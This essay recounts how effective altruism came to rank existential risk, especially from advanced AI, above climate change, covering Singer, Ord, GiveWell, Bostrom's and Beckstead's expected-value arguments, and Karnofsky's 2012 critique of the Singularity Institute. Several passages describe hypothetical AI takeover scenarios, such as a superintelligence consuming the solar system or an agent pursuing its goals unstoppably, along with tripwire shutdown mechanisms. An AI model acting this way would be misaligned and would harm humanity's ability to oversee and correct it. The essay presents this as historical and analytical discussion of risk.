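# Effective altruism and existential risk in the 2010s: AI, climate change and career choice

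## What effective altruism was, and what it meant by existential risk

Effective altruism is a social movement and body of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. It took shape at Oxford, in the United States and online between about 2007 and 2012, and got its name in 2011. Early members gave mainly to charities that fight malaria, parasitic worms and extreme poverty. During the 2010s, a growing number of them came to think that preventing human extinction mattered at least as much, and that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was one of its more likely causes. They took climate change seriously but ranked it lower, mainly because so many other people already worked on it.

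This history is now disputed because people from the movement went on to help start OpenAI and Anthropic and now work throughout the leading AI companies, according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial carried by Hindustan Times in October 2026. US officials attack the movement by name. The Pentagon has pledged that the country will never be an effective-altruist one, and the secretary of war has talked of "defective altruism".

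### The drowning child and the price of a cure

The moral starting point is much older than the movement. In November 1971, some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer thought people in rich countries were wrong to do so little about it. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes hardly matters beside a child's death. Singer used the example to illustrate a general principle: if people can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", they ought to do it.

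Distance plays no part in this principle. A neighbour's child ten yards away and a stranger ten thousand miles away have the same claim to help, as long as it can reach them both. Nor does it matter how many other people could help, since a crowd of idle onlookers at the pond would not excuse anyone from going in. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to spend the money on new clothes one does not need. He knew this was demanding, and thought that people ought, as things stood, to be working full time to relieve suffering of this kind. He saw the conclusion as a criticism of ordinary moral standards rather than an objection to his argument.

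Singer's principle leaves open which charity should get the money. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that this choice matters because charities differ enormously in how much good they do per pound. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) compares two ways to spend $40,000 on fighting blindness. The money could train one guide dog and its new owner in the United States, or it could pay for surgery in Africa to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, curing more than 2,000 people at less than $20 each. If all people count equally, the surgery is more than 2,000 times better, and spending the money on the guide dog wastes about 99.95% of the good it could have done.

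Singer, who used the guide dog example in a talk, later conceded that he should have spoken of preventing blindness from trachoma, not curing it. Some members preferred a much more cautious figure of about $1,000 for each case of severe visual impairment, which still leaves a ratio of 40 to 1. The forum post *revisiting guide dogs and blindness prevention* recounts that members have since mostly moved to other comparisons, such as what the United States will pay to save one of its citizens against the cost of saving a life where that is cheapest.

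Beyond the guide dog example, Ord took 108 health interventions from a standard reference work and compared them by disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), a unit that adds the years of life lost to a condition to the years lived with it, weighted by its severity. Someone who dies five years early after ten years of deafness, with deafness weighted at one third, has lost 5 + 10 × 0.333, or 8.33 DALYs. For every $1,000, the least effective intervention averted 0.02 DALYs, the median one 5 and the best 300. Moving money from the least effective to the best would multiply its effect by about 15,000. Ord warned that these were estimates and that the real spread might be narrower. But even if the best intervention were ten times less effective than estimated and the worst ten times more effective, the best would still be 150 times as effective as the worst.

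### Three groups

Ord had already applied this kind of arithmetic to himself. When he was an undergraduate, people often retorted that if he believed such arguments he should give all his money to people starving in Africa, and he found the suggestion more and more sensible. He calculated that the Fred Hollows Foundation, an eye-care charity, could cure a person of blindness for around £24. *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, reports his result that a professor who kept living as modestly as a student could pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime. That is roughly £1 million in donations. In November 2009 Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge a substantial part of their income to effective charities. After a year it had 64 members, who had pledged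 $21 million between them.

In February 2011, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started a careers project, first called High Impact Careers and then 80,000 Hours, after the number of hours in a typical working life. Money was still central to it, and one early idea was earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

GiveWell, the second group, began with eight friends who worked in finance. In their spare time they had tried to work out where to donate, and found that charities published very little about whether their programmes worked. They asked private foundations to share their findings, but the foundations refused. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former co-workers and began doing the research full time. In 2011 GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures,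 the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. They named their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became a separate organisation in June 2017.

The worry about AI came from an online community of self-described rationalists that grew up in the 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong. People there discussed how to think clearly and what might go wrong if someone built a machine cleverer than its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of these writers, had co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. The institute first aimed to speed up the development of AI, and turned to the risks only some years later. The rationalists had a good deal of contact with effective altruists. Ord, MacAskill and the researcher Carl Shulman had taken part in Felificia, an internet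 forum for utilitarians, and in 2013 staff from GiveWell, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and Yudkowsky's institute spent a week together at a summit near San Francisco.

The movement got its name almost by accident. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to become a charity under one umbrella organisation so that they could take on paid staff. They needed a name for the organisation and for the people involved, who until then had gone by the half-joking label "super-hardcore do-gooder". *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (MacAskill, 2014) lists the candidates, including the Rational Altruist Community, the Evidence-based Charity Association and the Big Visions Network. Seventeen people voted in early December 2011 (MacAskill's post gives the 5th, his later paper *The Definition of Effective Altruism* the 3rd), and the Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. The voters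 included Ord, MacAskill, Todd, Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Niel Bowerman. They meant the Centre to be a legal shell with no public presence, and MacAskill thought the phrase "effective altruism" too abstract to catch on.

Among the rationalists, Yudkowsky had used the phrase "an effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the vote. Kaufman (2012) quoted him in a later update to *A Name for a Movement?*, which collected the rival labels then in use. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wants to be "an effective altruist" has to think with the part of the brain that handles "unexciting inky zeroes on paper", and not only with the part that responds to a struggling, oil-soaked bird. He thought it too generous to say that he had coined the term, but the line shows how close his way of thinking was to Ord's.

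### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The idea of existential risk predates GiveWell and the Oxford organisations. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people are at risk) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). He called a disaster endurable if its victims could recover from it or learn to cope with it, and terminal if it killed them or permanently crippled their prospects.

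| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction would qualify, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if the population stayed at its present size. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom called disasters of this second kind "endurable", but he did not mean that they were acceptable or minor.

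This paper covers both AI and climate change, the dangers that the movement later weighed against each other. Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, in rough order of probability, and offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth. His example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, and kills the person who asked. Runaway global warming is eleventh, but he gives moderate warming as an example of an endurable risk. Under his definition, the case for treating climate change as an existential risk has to rest on extreme possibilities rather than central forecasts.

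Global catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it for anything that could cause death and destruction across the world, including natural catastrophes, terrorism, global warming and general AI. They left the lower limit vague, but would count a catastrophe that killed ten million people and exclude one that killed ten thousand.

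In the 1980s, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a disaster that kills 99% of all people with one that kills everyone. In a world of 7 billion, roughly the population in 2011, the first would leave 70 million survivors. Judged only by deaths, the two disasters are almost equally bad, at 6.93 billion and 7 billion. But 70 million people could have children and, over some centuries, rebuild. If everyone dies, nobody can rebuild, and everyone who might have lived later is lost too. Both disasters are global catastrophes, but if the survivors of the first do recover, only the second is existential.

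How far a risk counts as existential depends partly on guesses about whether humanity would recover from a disaster, and there is very little evidence about this. Bostrom was unsure whether people reduced to stone-age conditions by a nuclear war would be any harder to wipe out than other animals. A disaster that 1% of humanity survives may still lead to extinction later.

Some critics reject the distinction itself. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the threshold for existential risk needlessly high, so that planet-wide mass suffering falls into a lesser category as long as humanity survives it. Philosophers who find the concept useful still disagree over how to define it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether the loss that matters is one of potential or of expected value.

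### Expected value and the choice between problems

Expected value is a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose a donor can fund either a vaccination programme that is certain to save 100 lives or a research project with a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none. The programme has an expected value of 100 lives, and the project has an expected value of 0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 200 lives. A donor who goes by expected value funds the research, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

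The same reasoning applies to small changes in the chance of a very large disaster. Cutting the risk of an event that would kill 7 billion people by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. But the result depends on the probabilities used, and these are harder to estimate for human extinction than for medical treatments. Ord could take his figures from studies of real patients, while there are no past human extinctions to study. Bostrom argued that people have to act on their best subjective estimate because they have nothing else. He gave the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but he considered the test an existential risk given what people knew at the time.

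Members rarely had probabilities good enough to compare whole problems, such as malaria and AI, by expected value alone. They called this comparison cause prioritisation and used three rougher criteria for it. Scale is how much better off the world would be without the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it. Solvability, or tractability, is how much progress extra effort would make towards fixing it. 80,000 Hours later put numbers on all three.

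Neglectedness is the least intuitive of these, because it doesn't depend on how bad a problem is. The first people to work on a problem tend to find the easy gains and later ones have to look harder, so one more researcher may do more good on a smaller problem that almost everyone ignores. Singer's argument allowed for this. He held that other people's inaction doesn't reduce one's duty, but that money they have already given, or can be expected to give, does change how much is still needed. A neglected problem can still be a poor choice if it is hard to solve, and people sometimes neglect a problem for the good reason that nobody knows what to do about it.

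## The argument that preventing extinction comes first

Scale caused the most trouble of the three criteria. Doctors can roughly count how many people malaria kills each year. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. If those future people count, the problem is large enough to outweigh the other two criteria. This argument came mainly from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and led until the university closed it in 2024. He made the case in two papers ten years apart. Nick Beckstead, an American philosopher who joined the institute in 2013, defended it at book length in his doctoral thesis.

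### The four premises

The argument begins with the claim that future people count. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) assumed that a life usually has positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumed that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived, or on whether the person exists yet. Beckstead (2013) illustrated the point about timing in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* with an example from Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. The injury is the same, but an economist who discounted future harm by 5% a year would have to count the later one as less than a hundredth as bad. Few philosophers accept that conclusion. The assumption about people who don't exist yet is far more controversial than the one about timing.

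The next premise is that there may be a great many of these people. Bostrom used Parfit's estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and supposed that a billion people could live on it at any one time, far fewer than do now. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. He put the lower bound at 10³⁴ years of life if people spread to other stars, and at 10⁵⁴ years if most future minds also run on computers.

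Beckstead estimated how long civilisation might last. He thought it overconfident to put the chance of surviving for a billion years below 1%. If humanity survived that long, he thought it equally overconfident to put the chance of it settling other star systems and lasting 100 trillion years, until the longest-lived stars burn out, below 1%. Multiplying 1% by 1% by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of 10 billion years. Both percentages are judgements about what would be overconfident rather than measurements, and nearly all of the result comes from space settlement. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years on Earth gives an expected future of 10 million years, a thousandth as long.

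Extinction would cut off all of this at once. Parfit compared the death of 99% of people with the death of everyone to show this, and Bostrom added that the world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population. An existential catastrophe would differ from them because nothing would come afterwards. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to disasters that leave survivors. Humanity might never reach its full technological powers, or might reach them and waste them, for example by letting machines without consciousness replace all conscious beings.

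The last premise is that people alive now can change the odds. This claim is empirical rather than ethical, and in the talk *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves treats doubts about it as the most serious objection to the whole position. Beckstead pointed out that governments had already cut their nuclear arsenals since the Cold War, built bunkers, set up disease surveillance and tracked asteroids. From this he inferred that humanity as a whole could lower the risk by at least one in a million.

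His best evidence comes from asteroid tracking. The chance of an asteroid ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth in a given century is about one in a million, and astronomers now know where nearly all the large ones near Earth are. If an impact of that size would kill everyone, which is not certain, tracking alone has achieved close to the reduction he needed. There is no comparable evidence for the other measures. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk, but nobody knows how much this lowered the chance of extinction.

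### Bostrom's calculation

With these premises in place, Bostrom worked out the value of a very small cut in risk. He took the lowest of his population estimates and a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 0.000001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ future lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So the expected value is 100 million lives, or as he put it, at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. His second example uses minds on computers. He converted the 10⁵⁴ years into 10⁵² lives, gave that figure only a 1% chance of being right, and considered reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He valued this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His own inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the exact figures matter little when they are this large.

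In Beckstead's example, humanity has an expected future of 10 billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 years. If people everywhere made the present century go twice as well, they would add one century's worth of value, a hundredth of what the extra 10,000 years would add. This comparison leaves out the indirect effects of helping people now, which Beckstead thought might be large.

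Bostrom's calculation led him to a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He didn't mean it as an absolute principle, since people have other moral aims. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so the worst case under every option is that everyone is about to die, and following maximin would mean simply enjoying the time left.

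### Why safety comes before speed

The same large numbers seem at first to suggest that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should instead prioritize speeding up technology by any means available. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that 10 billion people could live around each. More than ten trillion potential lives would then be lost for every second's delay in settling them. With simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

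Bostrom rejected this because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that such a cut would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, which means that for a utilitarian, whether humanity ever settles the stars matters far more than when it does.

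The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people alive today. Those people will die of old age if progress is slow, and Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that technology would arrive in time to extend their lives enormously, so speed has to be balanced against safety. Whether safety comes first therefore depends on the disputed assumption about people who don't exist yet, which the physics of stars can't settle.

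### How the argument reached effective altruists

Existential risk researchers and effective altruists were already in close contact. For years the Future of Humanity Institute shared an office in Oxford with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and several people belonged to both circles. According to Muehlhauser's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, and sat on the Centre's board when he became a fellow of the institute. Bostrom commented extensively on early chapters of Beckstead's thesis, and MacAskill read every one. Ord, whose work had been about cheap cures for blindness, also commented on the thesis. In 2010 he had written a paper with Anders Sandberg of the institute and Rafaela Hillerbrand on how to think about risks when the scientific analysis itself might be wrong.

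Members could pick up the thesis's ideas without reading it. The Effective Altruism blog ran a summary of its first chapter, as a commenter noted under the LessWrong post *Nick Beckstead on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*. Beckstead also gave an online talk for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, as its *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future* records. Bostrom spoke on "astronomical stakes" at the movement's San Francisco conference in 2015, a year after his book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience.

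Effective altruists kept Bostrom's conclusion but changed the meaning of his term "astronomical waste". Bostrom had used it for the value lost through delay, and he told utilitarians not to make reducing that loss their first priority. *Astronomical waste*, an article on the movement's forum, notes that effective altruists usually use the term for the value that extinction would destroy.

For most of the decade the wider view had no name either. People spoke of those "interested in existential risk", even though Beckstead's thesis covered other ways to improve the far future. MacAskill and Ord began to use the word longtermism around 2017, and MacAskill defined it on the forum in 2019. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and MacAskill, cites Bostrom's 2003 paper and Beckstead's thesis as precedents, and argues for a similar conclusion from a much broader set of moral views.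 Members in 2012 or 2013 would not have recognised the word longtermism, though it is convenient to apply it to them.

### People who never exist

One objection is that failing to create people harms nobody. Beckstead traces it to the philosopher Jan Narveson in 1967 and gives it two premises. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was worse. It follows that adding a happy person to the world does not make it better. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the 10¹⁶ lives that never began would not count as part of the loss.

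Beckstead replied that the same premises imply that having a child who would live for a few years in constant pain makes nothing worse, since never existing can't be better for that child either. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. The usual repair, which Mogensen states exactly in *What does the future ask of us?*, is to say that an extra person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse, but an extra person with a life not worth living makes it worse.

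This asymmetry has an awkward result of its own. Suppose almost everyone in the future has an excellent life, but a very few have a disease so painful that their lives are not worth living. This future is worse than extinction under the asymmetry, because the bad lives count against it and the good ones don't count in its favor. Beckstead also imagined a case in which everyone alive freely decides to have no children and is slightly happier as a result. He thought something had clearly gone wrong in this case, though on the objector's view nothing has.

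A moderate version of the view gives people who might never exist some weight, but less than other people. Counting their lives at half value would reduce Bostrom's figure from 100 million to 50 million, which hardly weakens the case for preventing extinction first.

Beckstead admitted that his own position also has a difficulty. A philanthropist could either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. Most people think the blind people should obviously come first. Someone who counts the children fully would find this hard to explain, because the children would get sight and everything else in a good life.

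Bostrom answered differently, by considering how much of the case would remain if the objector were right. He supposed that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. He thought this made extinction roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, and "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He later added reasons that don't depend on adding up lives, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's idea that people owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project.

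These replies make it hard to be indifferent to extinction, but they don't all support the same ranking. Loyalty to a shared project, for example, gives no figure to compare with the benefit of malaria nets. Beckstead accepted in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of his dissertation, that if the assumptions about adding up lives and risks are relaxed far enough, health in poor countries becomes more pressing again. So a member of the movement who rejected those assumptions could accept every fact in the argument and still give to GiveWell's charities.

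### Estimates that rest on guesses

In August 2011 Karnofsky criticised a different part of the argument. He addressed GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to donors who choose by explicit formulas even when many of the inputs are guesses. He accepted the aim of maximising expected value but objected that these donors took the formula's output at face value. He thought they should combine it with a "Bayesian prior", meaning what they would have expected of such a project before anyone made the estimate.

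A simple case shows how this works. Say charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and both the charities and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve. The adjusted value is then

prior + (prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)) × (estimate − prior)

A careful study gives one charity a value of 3, with a standard error of 0.5. The fraction is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, so the adjusted value is 2.6. A rough guess gives another charity a value of 100, with a standard error of 30. The fraction is 1 ÷ 901, so the adjusted value falls to 1.11. If the guess were 1,000 with a standard error of 300, the adjusted value would fall to 1.01. Under these assumptions, a bigger claim with no better evidence has a slightly lower adjusted value.

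Karnofsky also posted the piece on LessWrong, where he offered it as a "solution" to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises something so enormous in return that, by the formula, you should hand it over. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) connects his post to a related problem, the optimizer's curse, in which anyone who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high. In a later piece on what he called cluster thinking, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky held that the less sure people are of the reasoning behind an action, the more hesitant they should be to take it, even if the expected value is the same.

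How much this weakens the case for preventing extinction depends on the shape of the prior. If the prior is a bell curve, a charity 100 times better than average is practically impossible, so almost no evidence could reveal one. But in Ord's figures on health, the best intervention did 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one, which suggests that the real distribution has a long tail. With a long-tailed prior, the adjustment shrinks a high estimate much less, and a project to cut existential risk could still look better than the alternatives.

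Bostrom, drawing on Ord's paper with Sandberg and Hillerbrand, argued by contrast that uncertainty can mean a danger is greater than estimated. If a scientific analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably far higher, so most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Both men can be right, because Bostrom was writing about the size of a danger and Karnofsky about the good a donation does. The danger may be greater than experts think even if nobody knows how to reduce it. Karnofsky's criticism therefore most weakens the fourth premise, which already had the least evidence behind it. A donor in 2011 could find trials of mosquito nets, but nobody could run a trial to find out whether a research grant had made extinction less likely.

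### Tiny chances of vast value

Some people accept the estimates but think it unreasonable to let a minute probability decide what to do, however much is at stake. Beckstead took this seriously enough to give it two chapters. He imagined a dying man who holds a ticket that is almost certain to give him one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with a very slightly lower chance of working, then for one worth a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 10,000 of them the man holds a ticket for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life that has about one chance in 22,000 of working, and he dies. (The thesis has each swap multiply the chance by 0.9999, which would leave him a comfortable 37%; its result fits 0.999.)

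In Beckstead's terms, a person who refuses any of the swaps is timid, because they turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk, and a person who accepts them all is reckless. The only way to avoid being either is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity leads to strange choices. To be consistent, it requires a limit to how good or bad things can get. Suppose that 10 trillion people suffering for a year is nearly as bad as things can get. A timid person choosing between two coin tosses would then accept 10⁸⁰ people suffering on heads, instead of 10 trillion, so that one person could have two pleasant days on tails instead of one.

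Recklessness leads to what Beckstead called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome beats any finite good. A fanatic would spend everything on a one-in-a-trillion chance of eternal life. Bostrom's simplest assumptions, which set no limit on how much value the future can hold, lead toward fanaticism, and Beckstead admitted that he had no solution. He recommended that people keep their inconsistent principles but "use them tastefully", which gives donors no rule for deciding when a chance is too small to pursue.

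Defenders of the argument can reply that work to prevent extinction may have more than a remote chance of making a difference. Bostrom thought estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical of people who had studied it. He cited an informal poll of mainly academic experts whose median estimate was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, though he warned that they might not represent experts generally. The British government's Stern Review on climate change had assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century, when it set its discount rate. There is little evidence for any of these figures, but if they are roughly right, humanity has as much reason to guard against extinction as a town does to keep a fire brigade.

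A single donor is in a different position from humanity as a whole, because one person's gift might have only a one-in-a-billion chance of making the difference. Whether that should worry the donor is still disputed, though people accept similar odds when they vote. The objection gets stronger as the probabilities shrink and the stakes grow. Cutting extinction risk by one part in 100 million, set against lives on Earth, offers a small probability of a familiar kind of good, while a cut of 10⁻²⁰ set against 10⁵² lives looks much more like the devil's last ticket.

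### If the danger never passes

An original criticism came after the 2010s from inside the same Oxford circle. David Thorstad, a philosopher who had worked at the university's Global Priorities Institute, argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think the risk of extinction is high have less reason to expect astronomical benefits from reducing it, because surviving this century is worth little if humanity is likely to die out in the next one or two.

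In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving the first century times v, plus the chance of surviving the first two times v, and so on without end, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. Cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would raise the total to 4.1, and eliminating it would raise the total to 5. Whatever r is, reducing this century's risk alone can add at most one century's worth of value.

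Thorstad did not conclude that the work is worthless. One century of value is still a great deal, though far less than 10¹⁶ lives. The difference arises because Bostrom's and Beckstead's arguments both depend on risk being very low in later centuries. For humanity to have even Beckstead's 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk has to stay below about one in two million per century. Estimates of 10–20% for the present century are hundreds of thousands of times higher.

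Defenders of the argument therefore have to believe that the present is unusually dangerous and that the danger will soon fall steeply. Parfit believed this and wrote that humanity was living through "its most dangerous and decisive period". Bostrom argued that the danger would fall once there were self-sustaining colonies in space, because no disaster on a single planet could then kill everyone. He also argued that a technologically mature civilisation would have few dangerous inventions left to discover, and very intelligent machines to advise it. Beckstead suggested that better surveillance or political institutions might also reduce the danger enough.

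If they are right, reducing risk now has astronomical value again. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every century after it. Cutting this century's risk to 18% then adds about 20,000 centuries in expectation, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad thought the arguments for such a steep and lasting fall were weak, and the evidence is thin. Space colonies would not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence that could follow them, and nobody has shown that institutions can keep risk that low for millions of years. All the value that Bostrom and Beckstead count beyond the first few centuries depends on this forecast.

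### What the argument leaves open

Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to decide what to do, and Beckstead was not sure that working directly on preventing extinction was best. He preferred the broader aim of putting civilisation on a better long-term path, and thought that better education, science or politics might do this as well as any targeted project. He also suggested that saving a life in a rich country might do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country, because of its wider effects on the economy and invention. That would reverse Ord's reasoning about where to give.

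The argument also doesn't show which risk is largest. Bostrom thought natural risks were small, since humanity had survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, and expected most of the danger to come from future technologies. He worried that new money would go to minor risks that academics already knew how to study, rather than to the risks from machine superintelligence, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism and synthetic biology. Climate change is not on that list, though he mentions it elsewhere in the paper as an example of a problem that needs nearly every country to cooperate. Beckstead did include catastrophic climate change among the threats to civilisation, alongside nuclear war, bioterrorism and dangerous new technologies. Neither of them used calculations to rank these dangers.

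The figure of 10¹⁶ future lives doesn't help rank the two risks either. If AI and extreme climate change could each end humanity, the same future is at stake in both cases, so the figure cancels out when they are compared. The ranking then depends on how likely each is to cause extinction, and how much one more researcher or one more million dollars would lower that chance.

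## How a leading funder rejected AI risk in 2012 and adopted it by 2016

Donors had very little evidence of how much an extra million dollars would lower the risk from AI. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, tried to work it out twice. In May 2012 he advised people not to give to the Singularity Institute, a charity Yudkowsky had co-founded, which by then worked on AI risk. Four years later he made AI risk a major priority of the Open Philanthropy Project, which gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. (The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it moved towards funds that other donors could join, according to the reference article *Coefficient Giving*.) He wrote at length about both decisions and what had changed his mind.

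Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he started GiveWell, from people in the rationalist community. He found the idea fascinating and saw no particular reason why a very powerful AI system would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed the institute's work. As he recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he took this to mean that experts had strong arguments against it, even if he didn't know what they were. In a June blog post by GiveWell (2010), his view was that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, though he would attend its Singularity Summit and was open to changing his mind. Nick Beckstead commented on the post that he had been meaning to ask Karnofsky a lot of questions about existential risk.

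In 2011 GiveWell set up GiveWell Labs to look beyond charities with proven programmes, and more people began asking Karnofsky about the institute. He discussed it with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, in an exchange they made public (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn wanted research into "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved abnormally. Karnofsky thought some of this work was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet.

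### Three objections and a theft

Karnofsky posted his full criticism on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. He began with the institute's argument as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would have a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and would reshape the world to get the highest score, and nobody could stop it. Most such formulas leave out most of what humans value, so the result would be disastrous unless the programmers had designed a "Friendly" one. The institute wanted to work out in advance how to do that.

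Karnofsky thought that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute switched one on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that its design was safe. The argument might contain a mistake, or the programmers might have defined safety wrongly. Cryptographers make both kinds of error after decades of practice at proving systems secure. The machine might also have a false picture of the world that nobody noticed until it had made large changes. In his experience, complicated plans usually failed unless people could test and correct them along the way.

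His best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user with its likely effects and some alternatives, and lets the user decide. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one, but has no goal of getting anyone to take it and no reason to trick them. He thought that nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to. Even Watson, the IBM program that played on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its top answers with their scores instead of speaking one aloud.

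If an AGI could also run as a tool, he argued, its makers could look at its reasoning, test it safely, and ask it how to build a safe agent. That might make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. He thought the institute was promoting the more dangerous design by assuming that any AGI would be an agent. Some people had told him that programmers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rival teams. He replied that programmers who ignored ordinary caution out of greed were unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness, because it would also slow them down. He proposed dealing with such programmers through better security.

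He also thought that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. Specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or AI might behave well by default, because programmers already judged a program's intelligence by how helpful its answers were. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He based both this figure and his other figure of 90% on judgement rather than calculation.

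The rest of the post was about the organisation. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year, and Karnofsky had seen no satisfactory public account of the theft. He thought the institute's staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational but lacked the achievements to show for it. They also seemed to him to spend more time on blog posts and "rationality training" than on AI. He could find no public endorsement of the institute's specific arguments from its well-known backers Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil.

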